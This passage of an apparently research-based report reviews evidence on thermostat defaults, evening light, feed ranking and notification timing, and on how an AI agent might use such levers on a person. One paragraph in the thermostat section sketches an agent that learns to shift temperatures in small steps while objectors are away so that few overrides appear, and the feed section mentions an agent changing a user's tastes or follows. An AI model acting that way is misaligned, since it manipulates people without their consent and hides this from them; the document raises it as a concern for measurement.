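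The feature was part of a software update called Eco+. It could cool the house a little before prices rose, then let it get warmer while electricity was expensive. If a household had set 72°F for the afternoon, the feature might raise that setting by 1 to 4 degrees, depending on a slider that ran from 1 to 5 and was set to 4 by default.

In August 2019, Ecobee invited a randomly chosen group of customers to install Eco+. The analysis covered 1,319 invited households and 814 others, all of which had owned their thermostats for at least a year. About 80% of the invited households enrolled, but only 367 turned on the price feature, because they had to enter their electricity supplier and type of tariff to use it.

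Comparing those 367 households with everyone else would have been misleading, since people who know their tariff probably differ in other ways. The researchers instead compared all the invited households with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to allow for the many that never used the feature:

effect of the feature = effect of the invitation ÷ extra share of households using it

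The invitation raised afternoon setpoints by 0.40°F on average and the share of household-hours with the feature on by 24 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimated effect of about 1.7°F (0.9°C) when the feature was on. By the same method, the feature cut air conditioners' running time in the expensive period by 7.3 minutes per hour, which is 88% of the average in uninvited homes. The margin of error is wide, from about 60% to 100%.

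The calculation assumes that the invitation had no effect on homes that did not turn on the price feature. That may not be quite right, because another 701 invited households enrolled in Eco+ without that feature and still received the update's other energy-saving functions. If those functions also reduced cooling, the 88% estimate is too high.

To estimate discomfort, the researchers used the thermostat's temperature readings and motion sensors. For each hour, they calculated

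D = M × (|T₁ − P| + |T₂ − P| + … + |T₁₂ − P|) / 12

Here T₁ to T₁₂ are the indoor temperatures in the hour's twelve five-minute intervals, and P is the household's preferred temperature. M is 1 if a sensor detected anyone moving during the hour and 0 if not. Discomfort is 2 degrees for a person who prefers 72°F and spends an hour at 74°F, and 0 for an empty house at any temperature.

On average, the feature increased discomfort by about 0.2°F in the expensive hours. Nearly all of this fell on the third of households where people were usually at home during the day. Between 7 am and 7 pm, their discomfort rose by about 0.5°F, while the average for the other two-thirds barely changed. Every kind of household saved a similar amount, 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. The person who accepted the invitation on a phone could therefore have been at work while someone else sat in the warmer house. The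 data can't show how often this happened, because they identify households rather than people.

The measure also depends on knowing what people prefer. The researchers treated each household's average setpoint for the same weekday and hour in July as its preference, but many people rarely revisit their settings. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (2026), Méndez, Meier and colleagues examined nine years of records from 1,263 Ecobee thermostats in California and found that 63% belonged to households that used only the three schedules supplied with the device (Home, Sleep and Away), with little difference in temperature between them. Those households' settings showed no drift over the years, as if people had set the thermostat once and never returned to it. If Ontario was similar, some of the "preferred" temperatures were little more than old defaults.

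People could override Eco+ with a tap on the phone or the thermostat. Blonz and colleagues found overrides on about 5% of summer weekdays, rising to just over 6% when the outdoor temperature passed 80°F (27°C). Overrides cancelled essentially all of the feature's change to the setpoint. Only 76 of the 1,151 enrolled households later turned the feature off by moving the slider to its lowest position, and 72% never moved the slider from where they had first put it.

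Blonz and colleagues conclude that customers were willing to accept a little discomfort in return for savings. The Delaware survey is a reason to be careful about that conclusion, but ignorance is a weaker explanation here because these were experienced owners, and 77% of the households had overridden their thermostats at some point. However, the 5% rate covers interventions in households with and without Eco+, so it doesn't measure how often people objected to the new feature.

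The trial also tested whether the warmer rooms led people to spend less time at home, for example by going to a café or the cinema to cool off. The sensors did not pick up less motion, so although the feature clearly changed the conditions in these homes, the researchers found no sign that it drove anyone out. They did not measure subtler effects, such as whether people worked less or napped more.

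### Why people overrode one thermostat and not the other

An earlier pair of trials in California had a very different result. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) studied 1,385 households that had volunteered at shopping centres, markets and festivals. They offered a random half a free Honeywell smart thermostat with professional installation, and 73% of that half had one installed. The other half kept their existing thermostats.

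The new thermostat had an app, a weekly schedule, and messages comparing a household's settings with those of similar homes. Engineering models predicted that it would save 1.3% of a home's electricity and 4.0% of its gas. The researchers estimated that over 18 months it cut electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.7%, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

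Almost everyone programmed their thermostat, usually on the day it was installed, and their schedules were close to what the US Department of Energy recommends. But records from 372 households showed that people overrode those schedules about 1.7 times a day, mostly to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. The app may have made this easier, since people could turn up the heat without getting out of bed.

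Brandon and colleagues think these overrides explain the missing savings. They found that households whose schedules matched the engineers' assumptions used 8% to 19% less gas than the homes without the new thermostat, but no less electricity. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the households chose their own schedules and the thriftiest may have used less gas anyway.

Californians appear to have overridden their thermostats more than thirty times as often as Ontarians did, in large part because the two teams counted overrides differently.

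| | Eco+ trial in Ontario | Honeywell trials in California |
|---|---|---|
| What set the temperature | An algorithm that adjusted the household's existing schedule | A new schedule that the household had programmed |
| Electricity prices | Higher in the afternoon | The same at all hours |
| Months with override records | July to September | July to January |
| Hours counted | Weekdays, 11 am to 5 pm | All hours, every day |
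| Overrides counted | Towards more cooling | In either direction, for heating and cooling |
| Rate | On about 5% of days | About 1.7 per household per day |

If a third of the Californian overrides happened between 11 am and 5 pm, that would still be more than one every two days, compared with one day in twenty in Ontario. The difference in counting therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

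The size of the temperature change probably explains much of the rest. Eco+ raised setpoints by less than 1°C on average, and houses took about three hours to warm up enough to cause discomfort. The Californian schedules were stricter, with average setpoints of about 64°F (18°C) for heating and 79°F (26°C) for cooling. Méndez and colleagues cite earlier research on programmes in which electricity companies adjust customers' thermostats directly. In that research, overrides wiped out nearly half of the potential reduction in demand, and the size of the change was a key predictor of when people overrode it. The OECD result also fits this pattern, since the smaller cut in the default worked better.

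Timing probably mattered as well. Eco+ acted in the afternoon, when many homes were empty, while the Honeywell schedules ran all day. Californians overrode their heating most in the morning and early evening, when people are usually at home and awake. The Ontarians who used the price feature had also chosen to turn it on, and they saved money by leaving it alone during the expensive hours. Neither trial varied these conditions at random, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

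Some people override a thermostat as part of their routine rather than because they object to its setting. A few Californian households set their heating to about 55°F (13°C) each morning, which in effect turned it off. Because their return time varied, they used the override to turn the heating back on when they got home. An algorithm that counted every override as a complaint would mistake these satisfied users for its most dissatisfied.

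A low rate of overrides is just as ambiguous. People may like what the system does, or they may not react because each change is too small or comes at a bad time for them to respond. An agent with access to a home's override history could learn to move the temperature by half a degree at a time, mostly while the person likely to object was out. The record would then show few overrides, even though nobody in the house had agreed to the changes. A better test would be to ask residents what they wanted before showing them what the agent had done, and to check that they knew how to override it.

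### Defaults that people distrust

People sometimes ignore temperature defaults. *Nudges for People Who Think* (Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto, presented in 2026) describes experiments in which participants chose a setting for a hypothetical thermostat whose default ranged from 14°C to 32°C. Their choices were not systematically related to the default. Participants mainly cited comfort and cost as their reasons, and many suspected that the default was a trick, especially when it was extreme.

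In a second experiment, the researchers gave a reason for the default, based on comfort, money or the environment. This barely changed what people chose, and they remained suspicious when the reason conflicted with what they already believed.

Corvinus University reports a similar result from a study of 266 students. Asking them to assume that the default at home was 18°C did not meaningfully change their preferred temperature, but a short note on international health advice lowered it from 21.5°C to 20.5°C.

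These results conflict less with those from real buildings than they seem to. Someone filling in a questionnaire has to give an answer, and writing 21 takes no more effort than writing 18. In a real room she can leave the thermostat alone, and she may be busy or unaware that the default has changed. The questionnaires also showed people the default openly, so they could be suspicious of it, whereas many residents in Delaware never realised there was anything to suspect.

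The hypothetical studies are limited because nobody had to sit in a room at 14°C, but they still suggest a limit on what an agent could do with a default alone. People have firm ideas about temperature, and a clearly visible setting that is far from those ideas is likely to make them wary. A small change that they don't see would avoid that problem.

### Food and light

The position of food is another physical condition that can affect what people do. A grocery agent already controls part of it by choosing what comes into the house. The best summary is *Altering the availability or proximity of food, alcohol, and tobacco products to change their selection and consumption* (2019), a systematic review by Hollands, Carter and colleagues for Cochrane, whose reviews follow strict methods. They found 24 eligible studies, all about food.

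Placing food farther away reduced how much of it people ate by 0.60 standard deviations, based on 12 studies with 1,098 participants. Offering fewer options of a particular kind of food reduced how often people selected it by 1.13 standard deviations, but that estimate came from only two studies with 154 participants. There is good reason to doubt that the effects are this large. The reviewers rated the certainty of both estimates as low and had concerns about bias in 20 of the 24 studies. Most of the studies also took place in laboratories, where participants can't look for food elsewhere as they could at home.

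Evening light has well-documented effects on the body, including on melatonin, a hormone that the body releases at night and that helps regulate sleep. In *Exposure to Room Light before Bedtime Suppresses Melatonin Onset and Shortens Melatonin Duration in Humans*, Gooley, Chamberlain and colleagues (2011) studied 116 people under controlled lighting. Compared with very dim light, ordinary room light in the hours before bed delayed melatonin release in 99% of participants and shortened its duration by about 90 minutes.

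People also differ greatly in their sensitivity to evening light. In *High sensitivity and interindividual variability in the response of the human circadian system to evening light* (2019), Phillips, Vidafar and colleagues tested 55 people and found a more than fiftyfold difference between the most and least sensitive. A lamp setting that hardly affects one person could delay another's melatonin considerably. An agent with sleep records from a person's watch might be able to tell how sensitive that person is.

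There is much less evidence on behaviour. Both experiments measured a hormone in a laboratory, not when people at home decide to go to bed. Nelson-Poteet cites an experiment by Heydarian and colleagues (2016) in which default light settings led people to make more energy-efficient lighting choices, but that concerns electricity, not sleep. The melatonin evidence suggests that dimming Nadia's lamps should have made it easier for her to fall asleep, but it may not have got her away from the television.

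## Social media feeds: changing what people see and in what order

A social media feed acts on attention by determining which posts a person sees and in what order, whereas lamps and thermostats act on the body. Other people write the posts, so the ranking system influences the reader only through selection and order, much as a grocery agent does when it picks one coffee out of forty. Researchers have run field experiments that randomly assigned tens of thousands of people to different rankings. The ranking systems they tested are much simpler than AI agents, although some of the newer ones use language models to judge posts.

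### How a system ranks a feed

A typical ranking system gathers candidate posts, predicts how the person would react to each, and combines the predictions into a score that sets the order. X, formerly Twitter, published code for its version on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The system draws candidates from the accounts a person follows and from a search across the rest of the platform, according to xAI's documentation, *X algorithm*. A model based on Grok, xAI's language model, predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, such as a like or a reply. In May 2026, xAI added more sources, including one for ads and one for accounts the person might want to follow.

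The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P("not interested") + …

Each P is the predicted probability of a reaction, and each w is the weight given to that reaction. Suppose a like counts for 1, a reply for 10 and a tap on "not interested" for −50. Nadia's cousin posts a photo of her garden. The system predicts a 20% chance that Nadia will like it, a 1% chance that she will reply and a 0.1% chance that she will tap "not interested", so the photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25. A stranger's angry post about parking charges has chances of 5%, 6% and 0.4% for the same three reactions, so it scores 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.45 and appears first. If the company cut the weight on replies to 5, the photo would score 0.20 and the angry post 0.15, and Nadia would see the photo first.

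Those weights are invented, and real ones change often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* points out that negative feedback had a high weight in an earlier formula that Twitter published, so people could improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether releasing part of the code makes X's priorities clear, because Grok's role in them is still uncertain. Even the complete code would not show how a ranking affects the people who read the feed.

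### What people react to and what they say they want

Scoring posts by reactions mistakes attention for approval, much as one might mistake an untouched thermostat for consent. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between attention and approval on Twitter in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each of 806 people's ranked feeds, and also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

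Compared with the newest tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. But when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the ranked political tweets lower than the newest political tweets, by 0.18, though they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06.

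Survey answers aren't always a better guide than clicks, since someone may enjoy a quarrel but be reluctant to admit it. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each rated about twenty tweets in a sitting, unlike how people normally read a feed. The audit is good evidence of what the ranking selected and how people felt right after reading the tweets, but it can't show whether those feelings lasted.

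### Switching the ranking off

The largest experiments on lasting effects date from the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to change what consenting users saw. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, a random group on each platform had a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the others kept Meta's usual ranking.

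People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But their political attitudes, including hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarization), did not change detectably.

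In a second experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. These users saw much less political news and clicked less, but their attitudes again didn't change. They also knew less about the news, because more of the reshared content had come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* (Grossmann, 2023) summarises a third experiment, in which reducing posts from politically like-minded sources also left attitudes unchanged.

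Under the project's terms, Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published. That makes the results more credible than a company's own research. But the participants were already used to Meta's ranking, and removing it after years of exposure may not undo its effects.

### Switching it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching users from a ranked feed to a chronological one and the reverse. In summer 2023, when X let users choose between the two, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which was X's default.

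The ranking changed the views of people who were new to it. Among the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed became more engaged with X, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off changed political views by only 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between parties.

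Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 27% more posts from political activists, 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Some people new to the ranking followed accounts they found there. By the end of the study, 11.7% of people new to the ranking followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. A person who later turns the ranking off still follows those accounts and sees their posts in the chronological feed.

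A chronological feed is an imperfect reference policy for measuring an agent's influence. It is a fixed rule that favours nobody, but it draws on a list of accounts that the ranking helped to build, so the comparison hides part of the ranking's effect. The same problem arises in Nadia's home if the reference policy is "the lamps as she last set them". After a year with an agent, she could have chosen that setting because the agent had accustomed her to it.

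The explanation is plausible but not proved. The experiment never switched the ranking on and then off again for the same people, which would have tested it directly. The comparison of followed accounts included only 556 people. Participants who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, more often college-educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways that no survey recorded. The shift in opinion also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly affected.

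### Re-ranking without the platform's help

Gauthier and colleagues could only choose between two feeds that X already offered, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built their own for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. When a participant opened X in a web browser, an extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server, which reordered the posts and returned them. This added about three seconds the first time the feed loaded.

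A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, three of observation and seven of altered feeds, and 1,256 people completed it. One randomly assigned group had hostile posts pushed far down the feed, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. Another group had about 11 hostile posts a day inserted from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Both had control groups with unaltered feeds.

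Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Pushing hostile posts down made them 2.1 degrees warmer, and adding such posts made them 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, at about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees respectively. In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale with fewer hostile posts and 5 points more with extra ones, but the effect on emotions no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment. The version published in *Science* in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between the parties in how much people's feelings shifted.

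When asked afterwards, 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. This suggests that most people can't tell when somebody has reordered their feed. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, so the reordering was not manipulation.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for six months around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives:

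- moving up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning
- doing the same while also moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties
- replacing them with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable
- adding news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings

Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an altered feed would be less hostile than only about 51% of those without one. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of rising American polarization, which makes the change sound substantial. Hostility was one of only three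 main outcomes, out of ten, that changed detectably. Even the people who got extra news didn't know more about the news.

The extension worked only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, so participants could still see the platforms' usual rankings for much of the day. Changing someone's whole feed may therefore have a larger effect. Researchers can also alter feeds on phones, though this is harder. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, describe a substitute app that showed people altered versions of their X timelines for 28 days. Of the 1,214 people recruited, 1,140 installed the app, but about half dropped out of the study.

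Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady and colleagues used this to assign 2,000 Americans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the reach of extreme and very frequent posters. The engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. After the election, people with the feed that limited extreme and very frequent posters enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.

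### Why the results differ

These experiments made different comparisons, which explains much of their apparent disagreement about whether feeds affect political attitudes.

| Experiment | What changed | Compared with | Length | Use of the platform | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Ranking switched off | Meta's ranking | 3 months | Substantially less time | No detectable change |
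| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Ranking switched off | X's ranking | 7 weeks | No clear change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Ranking switched on | Chronological feed | 7 weeks | More engagement | More conservative views on issues |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down or added | X's ranking | 7 days | No clear change | About 2 degrees warmer or colder to the other party |
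| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | Five new rankings | Platforms' rankings | 6 months | Slightly less on two, more on X | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Northwestern University, Bluesky | Ranking by engagement | Chronological feed | 8 weeks | No clear change in posting, liking or sharing | Network seemed more hostile |

Both experiments that switched off an existing ranking found no effect, which fits the idea that the ranking's effects persist through the accounts people follow. Switching to a chronological feed also changes several things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content, and such changes could offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the posts they expected to polarize people, which made a small effect easier to detect.

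Results also depend on what a study measures. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than political identities. A researcher who had asked the X users only about their party would have concluded that the ranking had no effect. Results depend on the platform too. X in 2023 carried a lot of politics, and its ranking favoured one side, so we can't assume that Instagram's ranking in 2020 had the same effect on opinion.

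The shortest experiment found one of the clearest effects on attitudes, so the length of an experiment explains less than one might expect. Its participants had agreed to use X every day and only through the browser, so their exposure was concentrated, and they answered the final survey almost immediately afterwards. The six-month trial is better evidence that an effect can last. Its 1.5 degrees isn't quite comparable with the 2.1 degrees from X, because the first figure is a change in the gap between two parties, while the second is a change in warmth towards one of them.

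The time people spend on a platform and their opinions can change independently. The strongest case of a feed changing what people do without detectably changing what they think comes from Facebook and Instagram, where switching off the ranking cut use substantially, but this result doesn't establish a general rule. In the six-month trial, the changes in use were tiny: about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit and 19 more on X. On Bluesky, people's picture of their network changed while their own activity didn't. In the published version of the one-week experiment, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

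In several of these trials, a company that monitored only minutes of use would have seen almost no effect. Researchers who asked only about politics would also have missed the largest behavioural effect in the table. The lost hour matters to Nadia whether or not her opinions change, because she could have spent it asleep.

### If a personal agent arranged the feed

None of these experiments tested an agent that curates a feed on behalf of its user. The browser extensions come closest, because they operated between the platform and the reader, as a personal agent would, and used a language model to judge each post. But they followed a fixed rule, while an agent could adjust its rule to one person. Training might even lead the agent to change that person's tastes, a risk researchers have studied in simulated recommenders.

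An agent does have one clear advantage over a platform, because Nadia can tell it what she wants. Milli and colleagues simulated something similar by selecting the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty that person had rated. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards opponents.

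So an agent that gave Nadia what she asked for might make her feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. A simple change to how the agent breaks ties might prevent this. When several tweets were equally wanted, Milli and colleagues tried choosing the less hostile ones instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. A tie-breaking rule, which a user would probably never think to ask about, can therefore change the political balance of what she reads. The simulation had only twenty tweets to choose from, though, so it can't show how well this would work on a full platform.

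Changes that make people less hostile may also make their feeds less enjoyable. In the six-month trial, participants with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that drop came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes, and adding news was also one of the two changes that clearly reduced hostility. An agent trained on user satisfaction would tend to drop the news, while one trained to reduce hostility would keep it, leaving Nadia a little less happy with her feed without knowing why.

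An agent with access to her account could go further than these extensions and follow or unfollow people for her. If she disconnected the agent a year later, its changes to the list of accounts she follows would remain.

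## Timing: choosing when a prompt or an appointment arrives

An agent can affect what a person does by choosing when messages and options reach her, without changing any of them. A suggestion to take a walk might get Nadia out of the house if it arrives as she finishes lunch, but during a meeting it would only interrupt her. Most of the evidence comes from trials of phone notifications and vaccination letters; the evidence on ride-hailing drivers comes from journalism. Some of the notification trials used software that learned from people's responses, but none tested an agent that also ran a home or a calendar.

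A notification contains words, but an agent can change when it arrives without changing the wording. The cleanest test of timing would keep the wording fixed and vary only the arrival time, and few trials come close to doing this.

### How a micro-randomised trial works

An ordinary trial assigns each person once, either to an app or to no app. It can show whether the app as a whole works, but not whether a prompt at noon works better than one at six. Klasnja and colleagues (2015) proposed the micro-randomised trial because theories of behaviour were mostly too coarse for designers to work out exactly when an app should act. This kind of trial randomises each person repeatedly, at each moment when the app could act.

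HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, was an early example. In the trial, 44 adults used it for six weeks with a tracker that counted their steps. It worked like this:

1. Participants chose up to five times a day, about two and a half hours apart, when a suggestion could arrive. Each of these was a decision point.
2. At each decision point, the app checked whether the person was available. If the tracker showed that she was already walking, the app sent nothing.
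3. If she was available, the app chose at random between sending nothing (a 40% chance), suggesting a walk (30%) and suggesting a break from sitting (30%).
4. The researchers counted her steps over the next 30 minutes, which was the short-term outcome.

The rules on spacing and availability come from *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a re-analysis of the data, and the odds from Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, who review earlier trials alongside their own. In its simplest form, the estimate is

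effect = average steps after a suggestion − average steps after no suggestion

with both averages taken over moments when people were available. Six weeks with 44 people gives up to 44 × 42 × 5 = 9,240 decision points, so a small trial can detect fairly small effects. It also compares each person largely with herself, since a keen walker contributes moments of both kinds.

Measuring the outcome over just 30 minutes is a weakness. If a suggestion at five o'clock only makes someone take her evening walk early, the 30-minute count goes up but the day's total doesn't.

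### Prompts wear off

In *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019), a HeartSteps suggestion added an average of 35 steps to the 253 that people took in half an hour without one. This 14% increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect started at 167 steps (66%) and shrank during the study. Suggestions to walk added 271 steps at first and 59 on average, while suggestions to take a break from sitting had no detectable effect.

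At an ordinary pace, 271 steps take under three minutes and 35 take only about twenty seconds. The fading resembles the falling acceptance of automatic pension increases, but the cause is unclear. People may have stopped reading the messages, or the novelty of being in a study may have worn off.

A much bigger trial, *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake Among Patients* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026), found no detectable effect on walking. It followed 287 people with high blood pressure for up to six months. At each of 187,517 decision points, the app had a 25% chance of sending a prompt. Half of the prompts were about activity and half about salt. Activity prompts increased steps in the next hour by an estimated 1%, with a margin of error from −2% to +4%. Dietary prompts did not detectably change how many lower-salt choices people recorded over the next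 day.

The dietary prompts did increase app use by 96% and searches for low-salt foods by 113% in the following hour. The researchers chose these outcomes only after the trial, and the increase is not surprising because the prompts encouraged people to use the app. But a company that counted only app use would have considered the prompts a success.

The app as a whole had reduced salt intake and increased activity compared with a control group, so it presumably worked either more slowly or through something other than an immediate reaction to prompts. A trial with a 60-minute outcome can't distinguish between these explanations.

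Lee and colleagues, at Google, tested whether software could do better by learning. They randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to one of four groups and analysed 7,711 who met the entry criteria and had enough data. One group got no prompts. The other three got one a day from the same collection, at 6 am or 3 pm. One of these groups got random messages at random times. Another got messages and times based on a survey that asked about their obstacles to exercise and when they preferred to hear from the app. For the last group, a learning system chose both the message and the time.

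After one month, people with the learning system were walking 296 more steps a day than those with no prompts, about 5% of what they had walked before the study, and 218 more than those with random prompts. After two months, they were walking 210 more steps a day than those with no prompts and 147 more than those with random prompts, though the second difference could be due to chance. Random prompts and survey-based prompts did no better than no prompts at all.

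This is the best evidence that learning from responses makes prompts more effective, at least for a while. It doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the system chose the message as well as the hour. But the system sent somewhat more afternoon prompts than the random group received, and Lee and colleagues say afternoon prompts worked better whatever the message was about.

*Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health and psychological well-being* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) reviewed 23 studies of similar apps, which adapt their support to the moment, and also found a modest average benefit, of 0.15 standard deviations. That figure is for whole programmes, so it doesn't measure how much the timing contributed.

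### How software learns when to act

The simplest way to time a prompt is to ask people about their routines, but their answers can be a poor guide. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied an app that sent toothbrushing prompts at the times when people said they usually brushed. An electronic toothbrush recorded when they actually brushed. The 69 participants had 1,808 mornings or evenings with both a prompt and some brushing, and in 47.6% of these the person had brushed before the prompt arrived.

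The researchers replaced the stated times with a prediction for each person, which the software updated as new records came in. It then scheduled the prompt using the rule

prompt time = predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty

where α sets how cautious the software should be. Suppose α is 1 and the software expects Nadia to brush at 8:00. If her brushing times are regular and the prediction is uncertain by only 20 minutes, the prompt arrives at 7:40. If it is uncertain by an hour and a half, the prompt arrives at 6:30, which makes it less likely to be late but more likely that she will have forgotten it.

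With the stated times, 43% of brushing sessions in the original data fell within three hours after the scheduled prompt time. The new rule would have raised this to 52%. Among the first 20 people to finish a new trial, the rule reached 59%, against 49% for their stated times. For one participant with very irregular habits, the rule did worse than the stated times. These figures measure only how well the timing fitted people's habits, not whether anyone brushed better.

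The software can time its prompts around toothbrushing. When there is no such event, it can learn by trial and error. It has several options with unknown results and has to balance using the one that looks best against trying the others. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. In the Fitbit trial there were twelve options, six themes at two times of day. Each night, the system predicted which option would most increase a person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to her usual pattern. It chose that option 70% or 80% of the time and picked at random otherwise, so that it kept learning.

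Software can also time prompts to a person's arrival somewhere. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm for an app-based mHealth* (2025) describes a trial for people with high blood pressure in which an app may send a notification when someone arrives at a grocery store or restaurant. For the first two months, it sends one on 80% of arrivals. Some participants then switch to a version that learns to adjust the chance of a notification to the circumstances of each arrival. A seller could use the same timing to offer discounts on crisps.

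The language-learning app Duolingo is a well-known commercial example. Its original "sleeping recovering bandit" system learned which reminder to send, though *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) presents it as a way of learning when to send reminders. "Sleeping" means that some messages are not available every day, and "recovering" means that a message works less well just after someone has seen it and regains its effect over time.

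Software can still improve its timing by learning how a prompt's effect recovers. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) studies software that must learn how each option's expected payoff depends on the time since the software last used it. Suppose a reminder gets a response 2% of the time if it comes one day after the last, 8% after two days and 9% after three. Over 100 days, daily reminders would get about 2 responses, reminders every second day about 4, and reminders every third day about 3, so software that had learned these rates would wait two days between reminders. The HeartSteps trial did not test whether the effect of its prompts recovers with rest. If it does, the fading seen in the trial may limit an agent less than an app that sends prompts at random.

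### Appointments that are already in the calendar

Booking an appointment for someone picks the time and makes attending the default. Gretchen Chapman and colleagues tested this with flu vaccination, dividing 886 patients at a medical practice into three groups, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician scheduled appointments linked to higher flu shot rate study shows*. Of those with an appointment already booked, 16% came in for the vaccine, compared with 5% of those asked to make their own and 2% of those who got no instructions.

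Two later studies tested appointment letters for Covid-19 vaccination. *Interventions for COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* describes an Italian trial in which Tentori and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 2,000 adults aged 50 to 59 to get a letter with either a booked appointment or instructions for making one. In Uppsala County, Sweden, residents born in 1971 or earlier got a letter with an appointment, and younger ones got a text message telling them to book. In *Effect of COVID-19 vaccination appointment letters on uptake by sociodemographic characteristics*, Varotsis, Hammar and colleagues (2025) compared people born just before and just after that cut-off, who should otherwise be much alike.

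| Study | Appointment booked | Asked to book | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu, one medical practice | 16% | 5% | about 3.6 |
| Covid-19, Italy | 13.1% | 9.9% | 1.37 |
| Covid-19, Sweden | about 93.9% | 91.95% | 1.30 |

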